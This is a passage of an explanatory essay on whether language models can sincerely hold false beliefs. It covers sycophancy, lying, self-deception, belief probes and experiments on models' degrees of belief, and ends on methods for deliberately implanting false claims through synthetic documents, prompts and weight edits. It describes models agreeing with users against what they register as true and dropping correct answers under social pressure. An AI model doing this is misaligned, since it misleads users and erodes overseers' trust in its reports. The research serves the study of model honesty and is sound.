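# Can AI systems sincerely hold false beliefs, and how would one test for it?

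## Four ways to say something false

A large language model is a computer program that replies to text with text, and assistants such as ChatGPT run on one. Language models sometimes state falsehoods. Researchers call it hallucination when a model confidently makes something up, and sycophancy when it agrees with or flatters a user rather than being accurate. Neither term specifies what the model itself takes to be true when it states the falsehood. We would need to know that to tell whether an AI system sincerely holds a false belief, as a mistaken or self-deceived person does. Work on this question draws on the philosophy of lying and self-deception, and on methods for examining the inside of neural networks, the kind of program that language models are.

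Suppose a user writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney and asks whether that is right, and the model says yes. (The capital is Canberra.) Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, opens with this example and contrasts two accounts of it. Under "blind agreement" training has taught the model to please people, and it cannot tell a user's true beliefs from false ones. Under "registered-but-overridden" it recognises the error and agrees regardless. The contrast is a good start, but "blind agreement" covers several conditions that have little in common. It helps to separate four explanations:

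- Ignorance: the model never learned that the capital is Canberra.
- Override: the model registers that the claim is false and agrees anyway.
- Indifference: the model's answer does not depend on what it believes. It would have agreed just as readily to Canberra, or to Melbourne.
- Conviction: the model had what it needed to get the answer right, and has come to believe that the capital is Sydney.

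The user reads the same "yes" in all four cases. Asking "are you sure?" may not help, since the model can repeat its answer in any of them. To tell the cases apart, one has to change the circumstances or look inside the network. The simplest change is to ask for the capital in a fresh conversation, with no hint of what the user thinks. If the model then answers "Canberra", ignorance is an unlikely explanation for the earlier "yes", but override, indifference and a conviction formed during the first conversation all remain possible.

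Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, ran a systematic version of this check on seven models. They asked each model multiple-choice questions on medicine, economics and business, repeating each question 100 times for most models and 50 times for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They measured how the answers scattered across ten options using Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), where p(a) is the share of runs in which the model chose option a. H is 0 if the model always gives the same answer, and 1 bit if it splits evenly between two. Then they asked again with fewer options, and after the model answered, they suggested a new, wrong answer and let it switch. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B switched on 7.0% of the economics questions where it had always given the same answer, and on 77.2% of those where its answers had varied. For GPT-5.4 on business questions, the figures were 13.9% and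 29.9%.

Much of what looks like flattery therefore happens when the model had no firm answer to give up. Guo and colleagues call the remaining cases, in which the model switches despite perfect consistency, "pure sycophancy". The data don't fully support that label. A model that drops an answer it gave 100 times out of 100 did have an answer, but it may have overridden it, never have been guided by it, or have changed its mind. Consistency also doesn't establish knowledge, since the experiment counted switches whether or not the first answer was correct.

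### Sincerity, lies and indifference

Philosophers sort false statements by what the speaker believes. A belief here is a state that represents something as true and guides what a system says, infers and does. Philosophers disagree about which systems have such states, and some scholars deny that AI has any.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* entry compares rival accounts of sincerity. Bernard Williams defines a sincere assertion as the direct expression of a belief. Kent Bach and Robert Harnish also require the speaker to intend the hearer to take the utterance as a reason to think the speaker has the belief. Williams's account is easier to apply to a language model because it requires a belief and a direct route from the belief to the words, but no thoughts about the hearer. On either account, a sincere assertion can be false, in which case the speaker has made an honest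 mistake.

Lying has no universally accepted definition. The traditional one, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false, but the comrade happens to be there. By the traditional definition, the prisoner lied even though his statement was true.

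Override meets the condition about belief, but it is much less clear that it meets the condition about intention, since a model might agree about Sydney without trying to influence what the user believes. Technical papers often use "lying" in a weaker sense. Pandey uses it for an internal signal that distinguishes true from false assertions, and explicitly makes no claim about intent. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* goes further and formally defines deception for learning agents, drawing on the philosophical literature. Its definition uses structural causal games, which are diagrams of cause and effect that include the agents' decisions and goals.

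A speaker can also talk without caring whether the words are true. Frankfurt (2005), in *On Bullshit*, called this "indifference to how things really are" the essence of bullshit. One of his examples is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about the Founding Fathers and divine guidance. The orator wants to come across as a patriot. He isn't trying to mislead anyone about American history, because what the audience thinks about it doesn't matter to him. Unlike a liar, who must keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, he can ignore it, and some of what he says may still be true. Similarly, a model that agrees with its user without caring about the truth will be right whenever the user is.

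Override and indifference can overlap. A model might carry an internal signal that "Sydney" is wrong and still agree with whatever any user proposes. It would then have registered the error and also fit Frankfurt's description. Calling the model indifferent adds the claim that it would have answered just as readily, and with as many hedges, if it had taken Sydney to be the capital. A single reply cannot show this, but a large set of replies can. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds a statistic on this idea, the Bullshit Index.

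AI researchers would usually call the Sydney reply sycophantic. A popular definition of sycophancy, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits to Sharma and colleagues, is the tendency to give responses that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a wider definition that does not require a factual error. It requires a cue from the user that invites agreement, a response that moves towards the cue, and a resulting loss of independent judgement or appropriate correction. Politeness, warmth and genuine agreement do not count on their own. Both definitions describe behaviour and leave open what the model believes. But Liang and colleagues define sycophancy as insincere flattery and agreement, and class it as a form of bullshit. Their definition assumes insincerity, which ought to be tested by experiment. A model that has really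 come to believe its user would be agreeing sincerely, and any fault would be in how it formed the belief.

Ignorance and conviction can both produce sincere falsehoods. Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, illustrates the difference with Jeff, a politician who accuses his opponent of backing measures that will damage public schools, when they are likely to help. In one version, Jeff believes the charge because his campaign manager gave him a credible-looking report. In another, he knows better and lies. In the version that interests Van Leeuwen, Jeff has become convinced that the charge is true because he wants something to attack his opponent with. The audience hears the same accusation each time. The misinformed Jeff and the self-deceived Jeff are equally sincere, but only the self-deceived one believes the charge because it suits him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry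 *Self-Deception* (2006) gives a similar minimal description, in which a motivation or emotion leads a person to acquire and keep what seems to be a false belief despite evidence to the contrary, and the person may behave in ways that suggest some awareness of the truth.

A model could come to hold a false belief in either way. If engineers trained it on thousands of documents that give Sydney as Australia's capital, it might believe them much as Jeff believes the report, and nobody would call that self-deception. It would resemble a self-deceived person only if it had good evidence for Canberra and something that works like a motive still led it to believe the capital was Sydney. The obvious candidate is the part of its training that rewards answers people like.

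### How a language model is built

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers have a network predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous quantity of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's weights, the many numbers that determine how it turns input into output, to make the actual next token more probable. The network learns that Canberra is Australia's capital in so far as this helps it predict sentences about Australia; no one enters the fact directly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows that a model at this stage continues a text rather than answering a question. Given the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, a strong pretrained model from Meta completes it with George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive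 order and the Gregorian calendar.

Ignorance also comes from pretraining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that if a model cannot tell incorrect statements from facts, ordinary statistical pressure will lead it to produce some of the incorrect ones. Later training does not fix this, the paper argues, because most benchmarks give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so a model scores better by guessing, as a student does in an exam. Such guesses are hard to classify under the definitions above. If a model is asked for a city and names the one it considers most likely, it is sincere about the city, but its unqualified answer overstates its confidence.

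Approval training turns the text-continuer into an assistant. Its main form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used to turn its earlier model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. A team of 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to the same prompt. The researchers used these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer by giving each answer a score. Finally, they generated answers with the language model, scored them with the reward model, and adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT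 to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

RLHF checks answers against the world only through the raters' judgement and what the reward model has learned from it. A rater who believes that the capital of Australia is Sydney will mark "Canberra" down. Still, the answers raters approve of are often accurate. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. RLHF is also no longer the only training that follows pretraining. Lambert places it between instruction tuning, which teaches a model the format of questions and answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains the model on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems.

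In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues described pairs of answers from one preference dataset by 23 features and tested which features predicted the human choice. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive, though people also favoured truthful answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found a more limited effect across three datasets. People preferred somewhat more validating answers on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The pressure to agree therefore exists but is uneven, and it may be weak for a plain factual error such as the Sydney one.

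Developers can strengthen sycophancy by accident. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

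While a network processes a text, it computes large sets of intermediate numbers, called activations. To find out whether a model registers that Sydney is the wrong answer, researchers can examine these activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property off them. Pandey uses one of the simplest methods, which averages the activations over 200 prompts containing true statements, does the same for 200 containing false ones, and takes the difference between the two averages as a direction. If the activations for a new sentence lie far towards the "false" end of this direction, the network appears to treat the sentence as false. This evidence is not conclusive, because a probe can pick up a pattern that merely accompanies falsehood in the training examples, or one that the network computes but never uses.

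Many current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, and people can often read these. A remark in the steps that the capital is really Canberra but the user seems sure of Sydney would be strong evidence for override. The absence of such a remark would show little, because a network can compute things it never writes down. The written steps are also output, so the same four explanations could apply to them as to the answer.

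### What depends on the explanation

A check for lying looks for a gap between what a model says and what it believes. It can catch override, but it passes a model that is sincerely wrong, because that model says what it believes. An atlas would expose a false belief about capital cities, but on questions that nobody can yet answer independently, a convinced model would look exactly like an honest and well-informed one. The four cases also need different remedies. For ignorance, the remedy is better knowledge or, as Kalai and colleagues recommend, benchmarks that don't penalise "I don't know". Under override the model already has the knowledge, and Pandey treats the internal signal as a candidate for monitoring and intervention. An indifferent model needs training that makes its answers depend on its beliefs. For conviction that same training would do harm, because the model would report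 its false belief more faithfully. Developers would have to correct the belief and whatever in the training had produced it.

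## What a system must do to count as believing

Override and conviction differ only in what the model believes about Canberra. If language models have no beliefs, this distinction is meaningless, and so is the question of whether they can be sincere. Philosophers disagree about what a belief is. Depending on who is right, we should look for one inside the network, in the model's behaviour across many situations, or in how well we can predict that behaviour.

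### Three accounts of belief

On the representational account, a belief is a state inside the believer that represents the world as a certain way and plays a particular role in reasoning and action. The natural place to look for such a state in a language model is its activations. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) collect five conditions that philosophers have placed on internal representations. The state must carry information about the world, help cause the system's behaviour, take part in recognisable patterns of reasoning, share the structure of what it represents, and result from a selection process such as evolution or training. They argue that language models meet all five.

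One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or describing the board. It learned to produce legal moves anyway, and there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them. The researchers then trained probes to read from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. The model had apparently learned to keep track of the board because this helped it predict the next move.

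Nearly every theory requires a belief to dispose its owner to act, so keeping track of a board is not enough for believing something about it. Goldstein and Levinstein call the evidence that models meet this requirement inconclusive. Models' behaviour in games suggests goals and plans, but it may not be stable enough to count. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers language agents, programs that combine a language model with a written memory. The best candidate for a belief in these agents is easy to find because it is a sentence in the memory. An agent whose memory contains "The capital of Australia is Sydney" would have the right sort of state for a belief, provided it relies on that sentence when it acts.

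The dispositional account identifies a belief with a pattern of tendencies. To believe that Canberra is Australia's capital is to be inclined to say so when asked, to go there if you want to see the parliament, and to be surprised by a map that marks Sydney as the capital. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends a version that includes tendencies to think and feel as well as to behave, and argues that people often have only some of the tendencies that make up a belief. For example, a woman may no longer be able to recall that an old flatmate's surname was Hughes, but would still pick the name out of a list. Schwitzgebel calls such cases in-between believing. He thinks that once we have described her tendencies, there is no further fact about whether she really believes the name was Hughes.

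Language models may be in between believing and not believing even ordinary facts. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) told models falsehoods such as "Barcelona is the capital of Spain". When a model corrected them, they kept up the pressure without offering any evidence about Spain. In some conversations they first established that the model and the user were friends and that friendship required trust. Models including Gemini and DeepSeek Reasoner then accepted that Barcelona was the capital. The researchers were searching for any line of conversation that worked, so their results show that such conversations exist but not how common they are. Some newer models held out for longer. A model that answers "Madrid" to nearly everyone and "Barcelona" to an insistent friend has most of the tendencies of someone who believes that Madrid is the capital, but it lacks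 one we would take for granted in a person, which is to keep that belief when a friend insists otherwise without evidence. If Schwitzgebel is right, there may be no sharp answer to whether such a model has overridden its belief or changed it.

For interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has whatever beliefs and desires make rational sense of its behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, quote a version Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman wrote with ChatGPT in mind, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. *AI Wellbeing* gives the example of an agent organising a party, which has many conversations in a day with little to connect them except its goal of holding the party. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are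 Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss a puzzle that also suggests that models have beliefs and desires. Models sometimes use a new name for a new thing, which is hard to explain if they only pass on what people have already written, as a library does.

Interpretationism need not count a thermostat as believing that the room is cold, even though it behaves as if it does, because we can predict it just as well from its wiring. This is not true of a chatbot. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts an interpretationist definition for practical purposes, but warns that it can be much harder to apply to models than to people or animals. A change of context easily changes what a model seems to believe, and models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

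These accounts can lead to different verdicts on override. Suppose a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model agrees while its activations mark the claim as false. A representationalist will say that the model believes the capital is Canberra, as long as the internal mark has the right role. An interpretationist will look at what else the model does. If the user wants to visit the national parliament and the model books a flight to Canberra, the best explanation is that it believes the capital is Canberra and is humouring the user. If it books a flight to Sydney, that explanation is much weaker. The previous section's working definition of belief, a representation that guides what a system does, requires both internal and behavioural evidence.

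### The argument that a word predictor believes nothing

Some researchers think it is a mistake to say that a language model believes anything, because it only predicts words. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make this argument about meaning, which they define as the relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate by them. These intentions concern things outside language, like windows and bank accounts, but text contains only the expressions. A system trained only on text therefore cannot learn the relation, however much text it gets.

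They illustrate this with two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who chat through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict how one of them replies to the other. Then it cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It handles small talk well, and when the remaining islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can get by with "Cool idea, great job!" But when a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it can't give a useful answer, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears and sticks.

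Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a leading model at the time, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's assistants give sensible advice, which counts against the prediction that a system trained on text would fail such a test. It does not settle the argument, because developers no longer train assistants on raw text alone. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with images, or from examples in which people have labelled how sentences relate to each other. Training on human ratings and on problems with checkable answers arguably adds the same sort of information.

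Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, applies a similar argument to belief. In his example, Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says Burundi. A simple chatbot gives the same answer. Bob can check a map, ask somebody or change his mind, whereas the network at the core of the chatbot calculates which words are likely to come next. Shanahan argues that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" does not amount to knowing anything about Rwanda, just as knowing that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" does not amount to knowing anything about twinkling. In his view, a system has beliefs about the world only if it can revise them appropriately in the light of evidence from the world.

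Approval training makes little difference to this argument. Shanahan imagines a divisive politician, Boris Frump. Before approval training, a model might complete "Boris Frump is a" with either high praise or an obscenity. Afterwards, it produces the likely words that raters would most approve of, perhaps "a well-known politician". Neither completion reveals the model's opinion of Frump. If this account is complete, a sycophantic answer can never be override or conviction, and is closest to indifference.

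In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan rejects the view, which some readers had attributed to him, that a language model is "just" a next-word predictor and so could never believe anything. His point was about when the word "belief" is appropriate, and he thinks it becomes more so as engineers add to the bare network, first a loop that lets it converse, then images, web searches, the ability to run code and perhaps a body. He thinks the word was originally used in situations like one where a person asks whether a pot is full, and another goes to look and reports back. An assistant that looks up Australia's capital and corrects itself does a modest version of this.

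Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argue that predicting words does not rule out having beliefs. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), they restate their reason, which is that the goal of a system's training does not determine how the system achieves it. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants, whether or not their beliefs were true, yet people do track the truth in some areas because it helps. Similarly, a network might predict text about the world better by keeping track of which claims are true. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) also allows that a mechanism for predicting words could in principle use their meanings. Othello-GPT is a small example of a system that represents a board although nobody trained it to.

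The reply is convincing, but it does not settle whether models do track the truth, as Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge. The reply also applies to approval training, since a system trained to please raters might succeed by tracking what is true, what raters think is true, or both.

### Degrees of belief

People are usually surer of some things than others, so philosophers also speak of degrees of belief, or credences. AI researchers routinely attribute credences to models. Keeling and Street (2024) make three claims about this practice in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*.

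Their semantic claim is that researchers who call a model 75% confident generally mean it literally. Researchers also attribute to models confidence in claims about films and history, so the phrase is not shorthand for the probability of the next word. Many of them want models to be honest as well as calibrated, where calibrated means that 80% of the claims a model rates at 80% are true. They point out that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person.

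Models plausibly have degrees of belief, but the evidence is inconclusive. Probes can predict from a model's activations, better than chance, whether a sentence is true, but in principle they could also do this if the model had desires whose strength happened to match whether the sentences were true. And a network could mark claims as true or false without having degrees of confidence in them.

Keeling and Street's epistemic claim is that even if models have degrees of belief, the usual methods may not measure them. The simplest method is to ask for a number, but a model picks its words partly at random, and might have given a different number. Another is to repeat a question many times and count the answers, as Guo and colleagues did with their entropy measure. These counts depend on a setting called temperature. The network gives each possible next token k a score x_k, and the program converts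 the scores to probabilities with the formula

p_k = e^(x_k/T) / Σ e^(x_i/T),

where T is the temperature. If only two answers are possible and their scores are 2 and 1, the model gives the first answer 73% of the time at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2. A belief should not change when a user turns a dial. Keeling and Street suggest fixing T at the value used in training, typically 1, but they still see no positive reason to think that the counts reveal a degree of belief.

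Researchers can also read the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" directly, instead of sampling answers. But this is the probability of a token, not of the claim that a belief would be about. "Sure" and "absolutely" also mean yes, and it is unclear how to count "probably" or "unsure". The probabilities also shift when researchers reword the question.

### What a belief inside the network would look like

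Economists can measure people's degrees of belief by paying them for accurate predictions. Suppose you announce a probability x for some event and receive 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it happens and 1 − x² dollars if it does not. You maximise your expected winnings by announcing the probability you actually believe. A language model cannot receive the money and may have no desire for it, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking inside the network instead. Researchers have an advantage over psychologists here, because they can read every activation in the network, change any of them, and rerun it from the same state. Herrmann and Levinstein give four criteria for a belief-like representation, which are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and a representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

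Accuracy applies to claims on which a capable model ought to have true beliefs. A representation passes if we can use it to tell true claims like "Paris is the capital of France" from false ones like "Penguins can fly". Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs should help to explain why the model performs so well. Accuracy is not sufficient, since a probe trained on well-known facts may have learned to detect "true and easy to verify online" instead of "true". Some accurate probes also failed badly once the test included sentences containing "not".

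Coherence means that the readings for different claims fit together. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "The dog is to the left of the cup". If "Paris is in France" gets a high reading, "Paris is not in France" should get a low one. The readings should also extend to combined claims, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author", and roughly obey the laws of probability. Coherence is too weak a test to use alone, because a representation that tracks what most Westerners believe can be about as coherent as one that tracks what is true.

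A representation is uniform if one method of reading it works across subjects. For example, the direction in the activations that separates true from false claims about cities should also do so for claims about plants. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found some evidence against uniformity, since this direction seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement because, although a model might track the truth differently for every topic, nobody could then read its beliefs on a new one.

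To meet the criterion of use, the model has to rely on the representation when it works out what to say. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. It recommends the umbrella. Researchers then push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the representation, but if it still recommends the umbrella however far they push, it probably wasn't. Other cases are harder to judge because a belief's effect depends on what else is going on in the system. For example, true beliefs help both honest and deceptive models, but lead them to say different things.

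If a network contains a trace of "false" that never affects anything it does, then by the criterion of use the model has no belief to override. Researchers who want to establish override need to show that the trace affects something the model does, such as how it answers when nobody is pressing it to agree.

### How an accurate representation can reveal a false belief

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy only on claims that are settled and that the model has had every chance to learn, so their method can still be used to search for false beliefs about other claims. They compare this requirement to Davidson's principle of charity. An interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language starts with matters such as whether it is raining, and assumes that the speaker is mostly right about them. Without that assumption, the interpreter could never work out what the words mean. Once the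 interpreter understands the language, the speaker may turn out to be badly wrong about other subjects, such as monetary policy.

Researchers can use a probe in the same way, calibrating it on settled facts and then applying it to the claim they are interested in. If the probe classifies "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true, in a model that gets the other capitals right, they have found a possible false belief. It is only a candidate because the probe may not work on this particular claim, or may have been tracking something other than truth all along. For example, a probe that tracked whether most people believe a claim would classify a popular misconception as true even in a model that did not believe it. Calibrating on claims where popular opinion differs from the facts would reduce that risk. The researchers could then test whether the model uses what the probe detects, by changing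 the model's activations to move the probe's reading towards "false" and checking whether the model starts to plan, infer and answer as if the capital were Canberra.

Herrmann and Levinstein also considered requiring beliefs to be reasonable rather than accurate. This is closer to David Lewis's version of the principle of charity, in which we ascribe to people the errors we would have made with their evidence and training. Herrmann and Levinstein decided against this requirement because reasonableness is much harder to test, though they allow that it might suit models trained on specially written data. But for self-deception, reasonableness is what matters. Van Leeuwen's politician Jeff makes a reasonable mistake when his campaign manager gives him a misleading report, and an unreasonable one when he convinces himself of the same thing because it is useful. A perfect probe would give the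 same reading in both cases, so telling them apart also requires knowing what evidence the believer had.

### Predicting a model's choices from one number

In September 2026, Smolin and Wilder asked whether an observer who has seen some of a model's responses to a case can infer a single degree of belief from them and use it to predict the rest. They used 500 cases in each of three domains, and every case involved an unknown with two possible answers. In the medical domain, the model received a patient's profile, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In another, it received the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly playing a werewolf. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and had to judge whether the average outcome was higher under condition A than under condition B.

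Nine models received 16 prompts for every case. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, as one of five ranges, or on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these gave no further guidance, and the other 12 presented four decision problems in three ways each. For example, a model could be told to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%, told that missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one, or offered a bet that gained 4 points if the patient was ill and lost 1 point otherwise. Anyone who maximises expected value will treat all three alike, because a bet that gains r points or loses 1 is worth taking when the probability of winning exceeds 1/(r + 1), which is 20% when r is 4.

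Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model in which each case has one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, that they interpret as the language model's degree of belief. The probabilities that the language model states scatter around z. Its yes-or-no decisions follow the formula

logit Pr(action) = α + β·logit(z),

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). Each prompt has its own α and β, and β must be positive, so that a higher z always makes the action more likely. The model is equally likely to act or not when logit(z) = −α/β, which gives its decision threshold, and β determines how sharply its behaviour changes there. Take a prompt with a threshold of z = 0.2. If β is 3, the model acts 8% of the time when z is 0.1 and 95% of the time when z is 0.4. If β is 0.5, the figures are 40% and 62%, and the belief has little influence on the decision.

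After fitting these parameters on some of the cases, Smolin and Wilder inferred z for new cases from the three likelihood answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. One measure was how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, with guessing scoring 0.5. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variance in their responses. Weaker models did much worse. Their decisions changed gradually and noisily as z rose, while the strongest models came close to switching cleanly at the threshold. Weaker models also reacted to wording, and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models.

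A flexible enough statistical model can fit almost anything, so the more demanding tests are important. Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on two domains and two ways of presenting the decisions, then used it to predict responses in the third domain with the third presentation. Predictions for the most capable AI models remained highly accurate. Neither a second hidden number per case nor more flexible curves brought any detectable improvement.

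They also found that one plainly stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the responses together in the best models, but considerably less in weaker ones. This partly answers Keeling and Street. A stated probability is somewhat random, but a noisy measurement can still be a good one if it agrees with everything else we can measure. Keeling and Street, however, were asking about mental states that cause behaviour. Smolin and Wilder claim only that "belief" is useful for prediction, and say that a sceptic could accept all their results. Every prompt asked the model to reason before it answered, so a capable model might have worked out the odds afresh each time, by the same method and from the same patient profile. That would satisfy an interpretationist, but a representationalist would still want to find the mental state.

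The method does not require z to be accurate. A model that wrongly took a healthy patient to be ill would state a high probability, recommend screening and accept the bet, and z would predict its choices just as well. A sincere false belief should produce this behavior, but so would a lie that the model maintained across all 16 prompts. Smolin and Wilder gave the models no reason to please or mislead anyone, so the 90% figure applies to neutral questions. A stated probability may be a worse guide when the user has made clear which answer they want.

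### Who holds the belief

In the sentence "The model believes it", "the model" can refer to several things. Smolin and Wilder take three candidates from earlier work by David Chalmers, by Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin, and by Goldstein and Lederman. The believer could be the trained network, which is the same in every conversation. It could be an instance, meaning the network together with the text of one conversation. Or it could be something in between, such as the network while it plays a certain character.

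Whether we attribute beliefs to the network or to a single instance of it affects what an experiment can establish. Researchers who repeat the Sydney question in a fresh conversation are questioning the same network but a different instance. The instance that agreed with the claim about Sydney may have come to believe it during its conversation, even if the new instance does not.

Smolin and Wilder tested whether instances of one network differ in this way, using Gemma 3 12B and the stronger DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per domain, they had the model write five passages of reasoning about the unknown. They then had it continue from each passage five times and state a probability, giving 750 answers per model and domain. Answers that shared a passage were more alike than answers that didn't, and the passage accounted for about half of the variance in the stated probabilities for a given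 case. With the same weights and the same evidence, the model reached different opinions depending on how its reasoning happened to go.

In a second experiment they wrote 20 passages per case and continued each with all 16 prompts. They could predict an instance's responses to some prompts from its responses to others, generally better than they could from the responses of an instance with a different passage, and sometimes much better. The responses of a different instance were still useful for prediction, so beliefs about a case seem to depend partly on the network and partly on the instance. A false belief could therefore form during one conversation and be absent from the next, without any change to the network's weights. The passages differed only by chance, so the experiment does not show that approval plays a part in forming such beliefs.

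Shanahan, with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, has proposed describing what chatbots do as role play, and Shanahan notes that this lets us use human terms with fewer worries. We can say that Don Quixote believes the windmills are giants without attributing that belief to the actor who plays him. A network might likewise play an agreeable assistant who takes the user's word that Sydney is Australia's capital, while the network still represents Canberra as the capital. The same reply would then count as conviction in the character and as something closer to override in the network. Smolin and Wilder did not test characters, but researchers could do so by giving the model a different role partway through the conversation and asking again. A belief that disappeared with the role would belong to the character, and one that survived the change would be better attributed to the instance.

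## False beliefs put into models on purpose

Tests for false belief are hard to check on an ordinary language model because nobody knows for certain what the model believes. Researchers can make this easier by training a model on a falsehood they have chosen and looking for signs of belief. If such deliberate training never produced anything like belief, there would be little reason to think approval training could produce it by accident.

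The main way to put false beliefs into a model is to fine-tune it (train it further) on synthetic documents that another language model has written. Rowan Wang and colleagues describe this method in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (2025). They used it to replace a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects with plausible falsehoods, and to set up situations designed to bring out a model's bad behaviour. Anthropic now trains Claude partly on synthetic documents written to agree with the principles it has set for the model.

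A trap of this kind may fail if the model can repeat the falsehood without believing it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared three ways of implanting a claim and measured how deeply the model believed the claim after each.

### Twenty-four falsehoods

They used 24 false claims in four classes, according to how hard they expected each to be to implant:

- Five concern events after the model's training data ended. One is that President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariffs within days, before they took effect.
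- Five concern earlier events. One is that Kansas voted in August 2022, by 52% to 48%, to remove abortion rights from the state constitution. (Voters rejected the amendment.)
- Five are technical claims that sound plausible, for example that Roman concrete grows stronger over the centuries by absorbing methane from the air.
- Nine are "egregious", such as the claims that gravity follows an inverse-cube law and that Western intelligence agencies made up the Berlin Wall.

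Another claim in the egregious class is that professional bakers make cakes at 450°F (232°C) instead of the usual 350°F (177°C), and use frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract.

For each claim, the researchers produced a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. They then tried to get Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to accept the claim. To do this by prompting, they had Claude write 20 versions of a system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation, and kept the most convincing one. To edit the model directly, they used AlphaEdit, an algorithm that finds a layer of the network that holds an association, such as the one between baking cakes and 350°F, and changes the weights there so that the same input leads to 450°F.

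For document training, a language model wrote about 40,000 documents consistent with the claim, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They averaged 500 tokens. The researchers trained Llama to predict this text, much as in pretraining. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a tag at the start of each synthetic document, because otherwise Llama tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

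### Using the claim

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary pretraining. Its three parts are generality, robustness and internal representation. These overlap with Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for belief but omit accuracy, because the claims are false by design.

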